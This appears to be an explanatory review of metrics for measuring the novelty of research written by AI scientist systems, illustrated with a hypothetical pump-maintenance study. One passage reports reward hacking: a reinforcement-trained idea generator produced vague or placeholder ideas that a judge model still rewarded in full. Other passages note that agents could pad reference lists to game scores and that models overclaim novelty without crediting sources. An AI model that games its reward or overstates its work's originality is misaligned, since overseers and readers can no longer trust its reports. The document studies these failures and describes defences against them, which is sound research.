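# Measuring the Novelty of Research by AI Scientists

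## What does it mean for an AI scientist's research to be new?

An AI scientist is a system of AI agents (language models connected to tools and run in a loop) that carries out several stages of research, from choosing an idea to writing the paper, with little human help. Such systems have written complete papers since 2024, mostly in fields where experiments run on a computer, and their builders often describe the results as new. The novelty of a piece of research is how far it goes beyond a specified body of work that existed by a specified date. People measure it with citation statistics, software that compares texts, and ratings from language models and human experts.

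If a system mistakes an old idea for a new one, it wastes computing time and readers' patience on work somebody has already done. It can also raise a false alarm by rejecting a new idea as old, and then the idea is lost.

### Where a novelty score enters the work

Most AI scientists follow roughly the same sequence. The system first queries a database of papers and loads abstracts or full texts into the model's input. It then generates ideas, usually far more than it can pursue. A novelty check compares each idea with earlier work and keeps or rejects it. For the ideas that pass, the agents write code, run experiments, analyse the output and draft a paper. Another model then reviews the draft much as a conference referee would. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, which searches the literature for up to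 ten rounds before any experiment starts and drops ideas that look too similar to existing work.

In a simpler system, described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an off-the-shelf coding agent follows a written procedure to choose its own question within a broad area, new technology applied to a societal problem. The agent writes at least twelve questions and runs each through a list of checks, including whether somebody has already applied the technology to the same problem. It searches for prior work on its top five. Then it scores every candidate from 1 to 5 on seven qualities and selects the one with the highest total on five of them (impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability). Over five runs, the agent wrote 77 questions and studied five, giving the other 72 at most a short feasibility test. For each selected question, it had the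 rest of a twelve-hour budget for experiments and writing, and then a reviewer from another model family re-ran the study.

The agent assigns the scores itself, and Fujimura notes that nothing enforces them. The one safeguard is a blunt rule that the first three questions the agent generates can score no higher than 2 for non-obviousness.

Later in the research process, human time runs short. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of coding agents to work on optimisation theory and several physical sciences. Within weeks they had notes, drafts and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review. A novelty score is an obvious way to decide what to read first.

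But many of the novelty checks inside AI scientists don't consult the literature. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found that a model often relies on what it learned in training, or only ranks the generated ideas against each other.

### New compared with what, and when

A paper is new only relative to some body of prior work, as Liu and Zhai note, so ranking a batch of ideas against each other cannot show that any of them is new. The earlier papers that a measurement uses for the comparison are its reference pool. Liu and Zhai derive three rules that any sensible novelty score should obey on average. The score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content, and if the pool contains an exact copy of the paper, nothing in the paper is new. It should rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper. It should fall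 as the pool's time window moves later, because later work absorbs what the paper contributed.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents an automated novelty check for mathematical theorems that discards any supposed duplicate dated later than the paper under test. Without this filter, the check could label a theorem as a repeat of work published later.

Research can be checked for novelty against only part of the earlier literature. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) limits the comparison to about 70 retrieved papers for each query, because comparing with a whole field's literature is not yet tractable, and calls the result "qualified novelty". In *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) note that no knowledge base covers every discipline and period, so almost every measure captures only local novelty. Paywalls put more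 papers out of reach. For Gusev and Bernal Neira, calling a result new means only that nobody found it in the literature they could access at the time.

One earlier paper can refute a claim of novelty, but a search that finds none may simply have been poor. *NoveltyScope* (2026), a tool that assesses papers through a staged argument between agents, therefore instructs the agent defending the paper to name a specific difference from earlier work and not to argue from missing counter-evidence or a limited search.

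### One idea, several scores

Suppose an AI scientist proposes to predict when a city's water pumps will fail by running their vibrations through a program that cardiologists use to detect irregular heartbeats. Suppose also that an engineer tried much the same thing on railway bearings ten years ago. The idea may look quite new compared with seventy papers on pump maintenance, but most of that novelty disappears when the comparison includes the literature on railway bearings, even though the idea hasn't changed.

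If the agent tested the program on eleven pumps with no comparison group, the study would be poor, but the idea would be just as new. Human reviewers find it hard to separate novelty from quality. Liu and Zhai took submissions from 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and picked out the hundred papers that reviewers agreed were most technically novel and the hundred they agreed were least. A paper's group alone correctly predicted whether the conference accepted it in 93.5% of cases. Novel papers may really be better, but then we can't tell from a metric's agreement with such ratings whether it measures novelty or only quality.

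The hypothesis may also be false, since failing pumps may leave no trace in their vibration, but a false idea can still be new. Even if a computer has checked every line of a proof, somebody may have already published the theorem in 1970.

Even if the method works, replacing every pump after twelve years might be cheaper, in which case the idea is new, true and of little use. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, compare novelty with effectiveness on MLRC-Bench, where agents propose methods for seven machine-learning research competitions and hidden tests measure how well the methods perform. Ratings of the methods' novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with their measured effectiveness, where 0 means no relation. They add that the ratings could still be accurate, because effectiveness is not a measure of novelty. Research can also be useful without being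 new, and the water company would presumably be glad of an old method that worked. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, point out that replicating a known mechanism, or measuring how it behaves, can be a good reason for a study.

Impact depends on what other people do later. Mendel worked out the principles of heredity in 1865, but his work wasn't recognized for more than three decades, as Zhao and Zhang point out. They conclude that a novelty measure should depend only on how new knowledge relates to existing knowledge, not on its later influence.

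Only a set of ideas can be diverse. If the agent goes on to propose the heartbeat program for lifts, escalators and wind turbines, each proposal might pass a novelty check even though together they amount to about one idea. Fujimura saw something like this during development. Two successive runs of the same model each produced fifteen candidate questions without access to the other's, and seven of the questions matched.

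### Kinds of newness

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever had them (P-creative, for psychological) from ideas that nobody in history had had before (H-creative). Early discovery programs that rediscovered centuries-old scientific laws were P-creative at best. People who call an AI scientist's research new nearly always mean that it is new to the world, so the research must be H-creative for the claim to hold.

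It is hard to say even what counts as new to the language model that produced it. The model may reproduce an idea from its training text with no sign of having done so. Even when given the source, models often fail to credit it correctly. Du and colleagues had models write research proposals with the paper that established the central mechanism included in the input. In 137 of the 175 proposals that human annotators could judge, the model recognised that the paper was relevant, but in only 61 did it correctly credit the paper with the mechanism.

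They also measure the overclaiming. A language model rates each claim c in a proposal from 0 to 4, once for the novelty it asserts, ℓ(c), and once for the novelty it could still have given the earlier paper, ℓ*(c). The proposal's unsupported novelty is the sum of max(0, ℓ(c) − ℓ*(c)) over all its claims. Proposals written with the decisive paper in the input did not score clearly lower than those written with a different paper on the same topic.

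New ideas also differ in how far they depart from old ones, and the pumps can illustrate the range:

- A copy restates an existing method, perhaps under a fresh name.
- A routine extension takes the method that engineers already use on pumps and tries it on another make of pump.
- An unusual recombination joins things that people had kept apart, such as heart monitoring and waterworks.
- A new concept or problem changes what people can ask. Somebody might argue that pumps in a network fail together, like people catching an infection, and that predicting the failure of a single pump was the wrong goal all along.

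These grades partly overlap with Boden's three routes to a new idea. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. One of her examples is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump, an analogy that the invented proposal reverses. Exploratory creativity means working within an accepted way of thinking. It includes much more than routine extension, since it covers most of what even celebrated scientists do. Transformational creativity means changing a rule of the way of thinking. Her example is Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, made when chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. She concedes that there is no clear line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before.

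Zhao and Zhang find a simpler split in the measurement literature, between new elements (such as the virus SARS-CoV-2 in 2019) and new combinations of old elements (such as the first usable computer mouse, which combined electronics and a trackball). Researchers disagree about how much credit a recombination deserves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which studies AI agents that look for ways to correct misbehaviour in language models, offers one working answer. Its scoring guide gives scores of 41 to 60 to ideas that are recognisably related to existing techniques but contain a substantive part or combination that no single earlier method has. The guide scores surprise separately, because a method can be far from prior work and still obvious, or close to it and not obvious.

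### How the instruments work

Almost every automated measurement uses two tools, embeddings and semantic distance. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that a trained model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Semantic distance is how far apart two texts' embeddings are. A common formula treats the embeddings as vectors a and b and computes 1 − (a·b)/(|a||b|), which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. An idea that is far from everything in its reference pool gets a high novelty score.

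This measure needs few resources and is repeatable, but it responds to vocabulary and subject as well as to ideas. If the pump proposal were written in the language of cardiology, it would probably score as distant from the maintenance literature, even if engineers had used the method for years under another name. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) complain in *Debate as Reward* that such metrics often confuse semantic similarity with real innovation.

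A language-model judge is a language model instructed to rate work, usually against written criteria. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) divides the options into scoring one item, choosing between two, and ranking a list. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for a dental-hygiene chatbot, notes the known weaknesses that the order of the options can sway a judge and that judges favour text they have written themselves. Strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on ordinary chat tasks, but this is weak evidence that they can judge novelty, which requires knowing what others have published. Consistency isn't strong evidence either, since in one experiment two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that only weakly tracked a human panel's.

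A novelty score has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if it measures novelty. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, warn that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. They reviewed articles presenting 445 tests of language models and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

The usual evidence that a metric is valid is convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with another accepted measure of the same quality. For novelty, that measure is generally expert judgement. A companion test, discriminant validity, checks whether the metric agrees less with measures of other things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) shows how a metric can fail this test, using a popular test of social bias that ranks language models more like tests of reasoning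 do than like other tests of bias do. A novelty metric would be similarly suspect if it ranked papers just as ratings of general quality do. Desai, Truong and colleagues also note that the accepted measure used to establish convergent validity may itself be invalid, a problem that applies fully to novelty.

### What a faulty score selects

When an agent scores fifteen candidate ideas, with some error in each score, and keeps the highest-scoring one, that idea is more likely than the others to be overrated. Selection alone causes this bias, and having more candidates makes it worse.

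A model trained on the score adjusts to whatever earns points. Liu and Zhai worry that AI scientists could end up optimising for something that only looks novel. Salimi and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained an idea generator by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward came from a judge model that compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question. The generator began to produce ideas that were very long, vague, or full of irrelevant detail. At one point it started writing placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." instead of ideas. The judge, which was given both the question and the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its reasoning, matched it to the abstract, and gave full marks.

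That judge checked whether an idea matched a known paper, a task Salimi and colleagues chose because it is easier than judging novelty. They repaired the judge by having two agents argue over each idea before a third decided. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, the share of rewards that were deserved rose from 85% to 100%, though a fixed set of examples can only test for tricks people have already seen.

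Other builders try to block particular ways for a model to raise its score without improving its ideas. *DeepInnovator* (2026) keeps the model that comments on ideas separate from the model that scores them, so that an idea generator gains nothing by echoing the comments. *TIGER* (2026), a method for training a model to propose ideas that suit a particular researcher, rewrites each idea in neutral language before scoring its appeal, so that persuasive wording gives no advantage. It also penalizes ideas that largely repeat or repackage existing work. A frozen language model applies this penalty based on the researcher's request and a literature review, so an old idea that the review misses can still receive the full reward.

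## How do the standard metrics turn a paper into a novelty score?

Researchers who study science statistically were scoring the novelty of papers long before AI agents wrote any. Their metrics use the sources a paper cites, the words in it, and the later papers that cite it. None requires anyone to follow the paper's argument. Each counts something as a proxy for novelty, so the accuracy of the score depends on how closely that proxy tracks novelty.

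To see how the metrics work, suppose the AI scientist has written up the pump study with five references, four to articles in different maintenance engineering journals and one to an article in a cardiology journal. The paper doesn't cite the old experiment on railway bearings because the agent never found it.

### Unusual pairs of journals

Most citation metrics are based on the assumption that a new idea combines existing ones and that a paper's reference list records which ones. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, 2013) introduced the best-known of these metrics and applied it to 17.9 million papers from the Web of Science, a large citation database.

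The calculation starts by pairing every reference in a paper with every other, so five references make ten pairs. Each article then stands in for its journal. In the test paper, six pairs join two engineering journals and four join an engineering journal to the cardiology journal. For any two journals, a program counts how often papers published that year cited them together. It then estimates how often this would have happened by chance, by repeatedly shuffling the citation links between all the papers in the database while keeping each paper's total number of references and citations the same. The score of the pair is

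z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is the spread of the counts across the shuffled versions. Suppose papers cited the test paper's rarest pair together 4 times that year, chance predicts 10, and the standard deviation is 3. Then z = (4 − 10) / 3 = −2. A pair with a negative z is an atypical combination, because it occurs less often than chance would predict. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

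The median z describes how conventional most of the paper's pairs are. The 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the scores fall below, describes its most unusual pairs. Later studies use the 10th percentile as the novelty score. If the six engineering pairs all score about 120, the test paper has a median of about 120 and a 10th percentile of roughly −2.

A score of 120 is fairly typical, since half of all papers from the 1990s had a median above 99.5. Scores run this high because the shuffle ignores fields, so two engineering journals appear together far more often than it predicts. Only 2.67% of papers from that decade had a median below zero, while about 41% had a 10th percentile below zero.

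Uzzi then counted how many papers became hits, defined as the 5% with the most citations eight years after publication. Of the papers with both a conventional bulk (a median in the upper half) and an atypical tail (a 10th percentile below zero), 9.11% became hits. The rate was 5.82% for conventional papers without the tail, 5.33% for papers with the tail but a less conventional bulk, and 2.05% for papers with neither. The test paper fits the group with the highest rate, since most of its references are ordinary and one is far from the rest. But citations measure impact, so the hit rates don't prove that the score measures novelty. Uzzi suggests that being in the mainstream may explain part of the pattern, because a paper that sits mostly inside an established field has more readers who might cite it.

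The score also depends heavily on the length of the reference list. If the agent adds sixteen more engineering references and changes nothing else, the paper has 21 references and 210 pairs, of which only 20, or 9.5%, involve cardiology. The 10th percentile then falls on an ordinary engineering pair and jumps from −2 to about 120, although the idea is the same. Human authors pad their reference lists too, but an AI scientist rewarded for this score could learn to trim or pad them to improve it.

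The calculation also doesn't compare the paper with any particular earlier one. If another agent copied the pump study a year later, including all its references, the copy would get nearly the same z, even though an exact copy should get the lowest possible score under Liu and Zhai's rule.

The shuffling takes a lot of computation, as Zhao and Zhang note, and Lee, Walsh and Wang replaced it with a ratio in 2015. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula and tests the revised score against expert labels. The commonness of journals i and j is N_ij × N / (N_i × N_j), where N_ij is the number of reference pairs that join the two journals in that year, N_i and N_j are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and N is the number of all pairs. This is again the observed count divided by the expected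 count. The novelty score is the negative natural logarithm of the paper's 10th-percentile commonness. If this formula also gives an expected count of 10 for the test paper's rarest pair, that pair's commonness is 0.4 and the paper scores 0.92. A pair with 400 joint citations against an expected 1,000 would also give 0.92, although a shortfall that large is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Pairs that nobody had cited before

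*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) counts only journal pairs that no earlier paper has cited together, going back to 1980, so a rare pair doesn't count if it has appeared before. If earlier engineering papers have cited the cardiology journal alongside each of the four engineering journals, even rarely, the test paper scores 0 despite its z of −2.

Now let the agent replace one engineering reference with an article from a journal of municipal water supply, which no paper has ever cited together with the cardiology journal. That makes one new pair. Its contribution depends on how far apart the two journals are, which Wang, Veugelers and Stephan judge from the company they keep. For each journal, a program lists how many times papers from the preceding three years cited it together with every other journal. The cosine similarity between the two lists measures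 how easy the combination was to make, and 1 minus that similarity is its difficulty. The paper's novelty is the sum of these difficulties over all its new pairs:

Novelty = Σ (1 − cos_ij)

For the pump paper, we can borrow the counts from their five-journal illustration. In this example, papers cited the cardiology journal 3 times with a statistics journal and 5 times with a signal-processing journal. They cited the water journal 6 times with the statistics journal, 3 times with the signal-processing journal and twice with a hydrology journal. Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 3 × 6 + 5 × 3 = 33. Treated as vectors, the two lists have lengths √34 ≈ 5.83 and 7, so the cosine is 33 / (5.83 × 7) = 0.81 and the difficulty is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Two journals that share no co-cited journals would have a difficulty of 1, so one such pair counts about as much as five pairs like this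 one.

In a real paper from 2001, Peter Klein and colleagues showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that regulates genes. The paper cites 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, including some that joined *Gene Expression* to psychiatry journals. The nine together scored 6.89, which put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

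Far fewer papers count as novel under this measure than under Uzzi's. Of the 661,643 papers from 2001 in the sample, 89% scored zero. About 96% of new pairs cross disciplines, but fewer than 8% of cross-disciplinary pairs are new, so the measure doesn't just capture interdisciplinarity.

Two filters keep out trivial pairs. The calculation ignores the least-cited half of journals, and it counts a new pair only if another paper reuses it within three years. The second filter is awkward for measuring novelty at publication because it makes the score depend partly on later papers. Scoring a new paper requires dropping that filter and accepting some accidental pairs.

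Wang, Veugelers and Stephan also tracked citations for fifteen years, controlling for field, team size and number of references. They call a paper highly novel if its novelty score is in the top 1% of its field. Over that period, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited than papers with no new pairs. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being in the least-cited tenth instead of the middle. They had 95% higher odds of being top cited in other fields, but no significant advantage in their own.

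Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top cited when citations were counted over less than three years, and they became significantly more likely only from the fourth year. If papers by AI scientists follow the same pattern, early citation counts would make the most novel ones look worse than the rest.

This approach can miss breakthroughs, as its inventors acknowledge. A breakthrough can come from a new observation, a new instrument or the discovery of a species, and none of these requires citing an unfamiliar pair of journals. If the pump study had found an unknown kind of metal fatigue, it might still have cited only familiar pairs.

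### New words, questions and methods

Citations also tend to overstate how much earlier work influenced a paper. In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) point to a survey of 9,000 academics in which more than half of cited papers had only minor or very minor influence on the work citing them. They look for new language instead, assuming that a new idea brings new terms with it.

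They processed the titles and abstracts of about 75 million papers published between 1901 and 2023, using publications from 1666 to 1900 to build a dictionary of terms that already existed. For each paper, a program counts four things that appear for the first time in the whole collection:

- single words, such as "apoptosis" or "photon"
- noun phrases, such as "optical coherence tomography"
- pairs of words in the same title and abstract, in any order, such as "carbon" and "nanotube"
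- pairs of noun phrases, such as "enzyme" and "superoxide dismutase"

Some of these counts are much easier to score on than others. About 7% of papers introduce a new word and 25% a new phrase, but 61% introduce a new pair of words. An average paper contains 816 different word pairs, so it has many chances to include a new one. Longer abstracts have more chances, so comparisons have to allow for the length of the text.

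Suppose the agent's abstract contains the phrase "pump arrhythmia", which nobody has used before, and is the first to use the words "impeller" and "electrocardiogram" together. The metrics would count one new phrase and at least one new word pair. If the engineer who worked on railway bearings had already called the same method "cardiac-style fault screening", the agent's phrase would still count in full, even though the idea was old. A new idea described without any new phrases or word pairs would score zero.

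Arts and colleagues also exclude any term that occurs only once in the collection, presumably to keep out misspellings and accidents. Applied strictly on the day of publication, this rule would remove "pump arrhythmia", and every other new phrase, until a second paper used it, so this measure too depends slightly on later papers. They count any further use of a term in a separate impact score, which adds up (1 + u) over a paper's new terms, where u is the number of later papers that use the term. If twelve later papers use "pump arrhythmia", the phrase adds 13 to the impact score and the novelty count stays at 1.

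Counting new phrases distinguished Nobel Prize papers from matched papers better than the other novelty counts did. The text counts still missed some prize papers, including those behind the 2004 chemistry prize for work on how cells mark proteins for destruction. Text-based scores also correlated only weakly with citation-based scores, which could be because the two measure different kinds of novelty or because one or both are noisy.

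A count of new word pairs includes any two words that happen to meet in an abstract. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Combination of research questions and methods*, restrict it to the pairing that researchers usually care about, between a question and the method somebody used to answer it. They extract both from computer-science abstracts and compute two scores. Life-index novelty uses the age and frequency of the terms. Semantic novelty uses their meaning, and as Zhao and Zhang describe it, it averages three parts:

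Semantic novelty = (q + m + qm) / 3

The score q is 1 minus the question's highest similarity to any earlier question, and m is the same measure for the method. When a paper applies an old method to a new question, qm depends only on how similar the question is to those people had already tackled with that method.

Suppose the closest earlier question to pump failure has a similarity of 0.6, so q = 0.4. The heartbeat program is well known, so m = 0. People have used it only on hearts, and the heart question closest to pump failure has a similarity of 0.3, so qm = 0.7. The paper scores 1.1 / 3, or about 0.37. If the railway-bearing study is added to the database, with a similarity of 0.8, both q and qm fall to 0.2 and the score drops to about 0.13.

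Of the metrics here, this one comes closest to how an engineer would explain what is new about the pump study. But it requires a paper to consist of a question and a method. Zhao and Zhang point out that not every discipline works like that, and the metric may not capture a new theory or an unexpected measurement.

### Distances between texts

Journals are a crude proxy for ideas because a general science journal might publish both a paper on heart rhythms and one on pumps, and a paper that cited the two would produce no unusual journal pair. *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding* (Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto, 2021) still uses the reference list but measures the distance between the cited works themselves. It averages the embeddings of the words in each reference's title, computes the cosine distance between every two references, and takes a chosen percentile of those distances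 as the novelty score.

For the test paper, the program again has ten pairs. The engineering titles might lie about 0.2 apart, and each might be 0.7 from the cardiology title. Taking a high percentile of these distances would give a score near 0.7. The calculation needs only an embedding model and the paper's own references, so it is quick and takes little compute. But it doesn't compare the paper with earlier ones, so the hundredth paper to cite the same five sources would get the same score as the first.

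Every metric based on references can detect only new combinations. In *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) criticize most earlier measures for this and try to detect new elements of knowledge by measuring a document's distance from existing papers. Arts and colleagues compute a score of this type as 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the paper and any paper from the previous five years, so the score depends only on the most similar earlier paper.

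If the closest recent paper to the pump study has a similarity of 0.7, the study scores 0.3. The railway-bearing paper might have a similarity of 0.9, which would lower the score to 0.1, but it appeared ten years ago and falls outside the window. An AI scientist that used this formula as its novelty check would pass the idea without comparing it with the railway-bearing paper.

Raw distance has another problem, which is that typical distances vary from field to field. In a crowded field, even an original paper may have close neighbours, while in a sparse one a routine paper may have none. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, designed relative neighbour density to correct for this. It works as follows:

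1. Embed the idea and find its 100 nearest papers in a database.
2. Compute the idea's average cosine distance to its 50 nearest papers.
3. Do the same for each of the 100 papers, using that paper's own 50 nearest.
4. Report the percentage of the 100 whose average distance is no larger than the idea's.

Suppose the pump idea's average distance from its 50 nearest papers is 0.30, and 85 of its 100 neighbours have an average of 0.30 or less. The idea then scores 85. If its neighbours were all as isolated as the idea, the same distance might score only about 50. The score therefore measures how isolated an idea is compared with its neighbours.

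Wang, Cui and colleagues tested relative neighbour density on abstracts from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and from the journal *Nature Medicine*. They report the probability that a randomly chosen "novel" paper scores above a randomly chosen "not novel" one, where 0.5 is chance. Relative neighbour density reached 0.820 on the conference papers and 0.765 on the medical ones. A simpler metric, average distance to the five nearest papers, reached 0.856 and 0.699. When the "novel" papers came from medicine and the "not novel" ones from machine learning, the simpler metric fell to 0.362, well below chance, while relative neighbour density held at 0.795. The simpler metric probably fell because medical abstracts lie closer together, so by raw distance even a new medical paper looks less novel than an old one about machine learning.

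The labels in this test are odd, though. The "novel" papers are recent ones, including conference papers that the programme chairs had praised for novelty. The "not novel" papers are older and among the most cited from the same venues. Many of those were presumably very original when they appeared, and have close neighbours now because so many people followed them. A good metric should lower a paper's score as followers arrive, and the test supports that. But it gives little reason to think that the score can separate an original idea from an unoriginal one on the day both appear, since a dull study of a neglected subject would also have few close neighbours.

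### What later papers cite

The disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, draws on what happens after publication. It divides later papers into those that cite the work but none of its sources (n_i), those that cite the work together with its sources (n_j), and those that cite only its sources (n_k). The index is

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that, some years on, 30 papers cite only the pump study, 10 cite it along with its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. Then D = (30 − 10) / (30 + 10 + 20) = 0.33. A positive score means that people who use the work mostly no longer cite what came before it, so the work is disruptive. A negative score means that they mostly cite it along with its sources, as one more step in an existing line of research.

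Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) contrast disruption, which describes how research comes to eclipse its sources in later citations, with atypicality, which describes the sources it draws on. Arts and colleagues say the disruption index measures the nature of a paper's impact and is not a direct measure of its novelty.

The pump study's index can change even though the idea in the study stays the same. If 10 later papers cite it without its sources and 30 cite it with them, the index becomes −0.33. If the cardiology article becomes famous for reasons unrelated to pumps, n_k might rise from 20 to 200, and the original index of 0.33 would fall to 0.08.

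A missing citation can even raise a paper's disruption score. The pump study didn't cite the railway-bearing paper, so a later paper that cites both counts toward n_i, as if the pump study had broken with earlier work. If the pump study had cited the bearing paper, the later paper would have counted toward n_j instead. An AI scientist that misses its closest predecessor could therefore end up with a higher score.

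The formula isn't useful for a new paper, because nobody has cited it yet and n_i and n_j are both zero. The index is then 0 if anybody has cited the paper's sources since it came out, and undefined if nobody has. A copied paper and a revolutionary one would both start at 0, and so would the pump study. Waiting for citations helps only partly, because people often use an idea without citing its origin. Arts and colleagues found that papers using a new word were about 53 times as likely as comparable papers to cite the paper that introduced it, but only a small minority did, and fewer as the years passed.

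### Matching the metric to the claim

Shibayama (2026) sorts the indicators by whether they can score a paper before its reception is known, and by whether they measure recombinations or new objects, such as a new word or an unfamiliar kind of document. The choice between recombinations and new objects can change which research appears more original. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, applied both kinds of measure to over a million papers and combined each with citation counts to score creativity. Papers that applied existing AI models as tools showed the largest gains in creativity based on recombination, while papers that adapted AI models to a problem in their field did relatively better on creativity based on new phrases. These papers were by human researchers using AI, and the results are only associations.

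An AI scientist can use only some of these metrics when it checks an idea for novelty, because at that point it has only a paragraph describing the idea and perhaps no reference list. It can compare the paragraph with earlier texts, or extract a question and a method from it. Metrics based on references can't be computed until the AI scientist has chosen its sources, and the disruption index can't be computed for years.

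| Metric | Input | Waiting time | Can register | Cannot register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal-pair z-score | Reference list; all citations from that year | Until the year's papers are in the database | Rare combinations of fields | New findings with ordinary references; copies of an earlier combination |
| First-time journal pairs | Reference list; joint citations since 1980 | Three years, or none without the reuse rule | First links between distant journals | New ideas that draw on familiar pairs of journals |
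| New words and phrases | Title and abstract; all earlier titles and abstracts | Until a second paper uses the term, or none without that rule | New terms and first meetings of old ones | New ideas in old words; the difference between a new idea and a new name |
| Question–method novelty | Abstract; earlier questions and methods | None | Familiar methods applied to new questions | Theories and observations that don't fit the scheme |
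| Distance between references | Titles of the cited works | None once the reference list exists | Sources with very different subjects | Whether anybody combined them before |
| Distance from earlier papers | Text of the paper or idea; a database of papers | None | Unfamiliar subjects and content | New results described much like old ones; matches outside the time window |
| Relative neighbour density | Abstract or idea; a database of papers | None | Isolation by the standards of the field | New ideas in crowded areas; the difference between original and merely neglected |
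| Disruption index | Later citations to the work and its sources | Years, and the score keeps changing | Whether later authors stop citing the sources | Novelty at publication; new work that nobody cites |

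## Do those metrics agree with experts about human papers?

Researchers usually validate a novelty metric by checking how well it agrees with another measure of novelty, so the result depends partly on which measure they choose.

The easiest way to test a novelty metric is to compare it with citation counts, but people cite papers for many reasons besides novelty, as Zhao and Zhang point out. Some researchers assume that citations rise steadily with novelty, while others have found that they rise and then fall. Comparing a new metric with an older one is also easy, but it proves little if nobody has validated the older one.

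A Nobel Prize is better evidence that a paper contained something new. But prize committees also reward importance, and they often decide decades later, when the work's importance is well known. A metric that separates Nobel papers from ordinary ones could also still be useless for comparing two ordinary papers.

Authors know what they meant to add, but they have an interest in calling it new, and they can't account for earlier work they never found. Somebody who wrote the pump study without finding the railway-bearing paper would sincerely rate their own study as novel. An independent expert might catch the mistake. But experts are expensive to recruit in large numbers, and Zhao and Zhang note that experts tend to be conservative about highly novel work and differ in what they consider new. Experts may also let a paper's quality influence their novelty ratings, as ICLR reviewers seem to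 do.

### Journal pairs and expert tags

Bornmann and colleagues took their expert judgements from F1000Prime, a service whose members recommend biology and medicine papers they consider important. Members give each paper they recommend one to three stars and can add tags such as "new finding" or "confirmation". The study covers 23,206 recommended papers from 2013 to 2015.

Bornmann and colleagues compared three scores. The first is the revised version of Uzzi's metric, which is higher for papers that cite rare pairs of journals. The second is Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's metric, which counts only pairs of journals cited together for the first time. The third is the share of a paper's keywords that are new in its subject category. The team stated in advance which tags should become more common as novelty rises and which should become rarer or stay the same. The table shows how much the expected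 number of tags changes when a score rises by one standard deviation.

| Tag | Expected change | Rare journal pairs | First-time journal pairs | New keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New finding | Up | +7.5% | −3.9% | −6.6% |
| Hypothesis | Up | +17.7% | +1.6% | −1.3% |
| Novel drug target | Up | +58.8% | −4.1% | −12.2% |
| Technical advance | Up | +28.8% | −0.1% | −7.8% |
| Confirmation | Down or none | −13.5% | −0.7% | −3.4% |
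| Good for teaching | Down or none | −2.1% | +3.3% | +3.7% |
| Negative or null results | Down or none | −19.9% | −4.8% | −9.1% |
| Refutation | Down or none | −1.1% | +1.8% | +5.7% |
| Controversial | Unclear | −10.4% | +2.4% | −0.9% |

Some of these changes could be due to chance, mostly the small ones and those for rare tags. But the rare-pair score moved in the expected direction for all eight tags with a clear expectation, while the first-time-pair score did so for three and the keyword score for two. Papers with higher first-time-pair scores even received slightly fewer "new finding" tags. Bornmann and colleagues therefore recommend the rare-pair score and question the first-time-pair score.

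The rare-pair score also doesn't simply measure what experts admire, as many novelty measures might. Papers with more stars had more tags of every kind, including 14.9% more "confirmation" tags per standard deviation, but the rare-pair score fell as confirmation tags rose.

But the relationship is weak. The average paper had 0.85 "new finding" tags, and a paper one standard deviation higher on the rare-pair score would be expected to have about 0.91. The pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much of the variation a model explains, was 0.33% for new findings and never exceeded 2.84%. This is partly because experts gave the "new finding" tag to 70% of the papers, so it barely distinguishes between them. And since every paper in the sample had impressed at least one expert, the study can't show whether the score separates original papers from dull ones that nobody recommended.

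A paper's first-time-pair score can't be negative, because a cosine similarity can't exceed 1, but Bornmann and colleagues report a minimum of −152.86. At least some of the scores must be wrong, or come from a different calculation. The researchers also sorted the papers into three groups (no new pairs, some, and the top 1%), which should be less sensitive to such errors, and the results were much the same. The metric still did badly, but the evidence against it is weaker than the table suggests.

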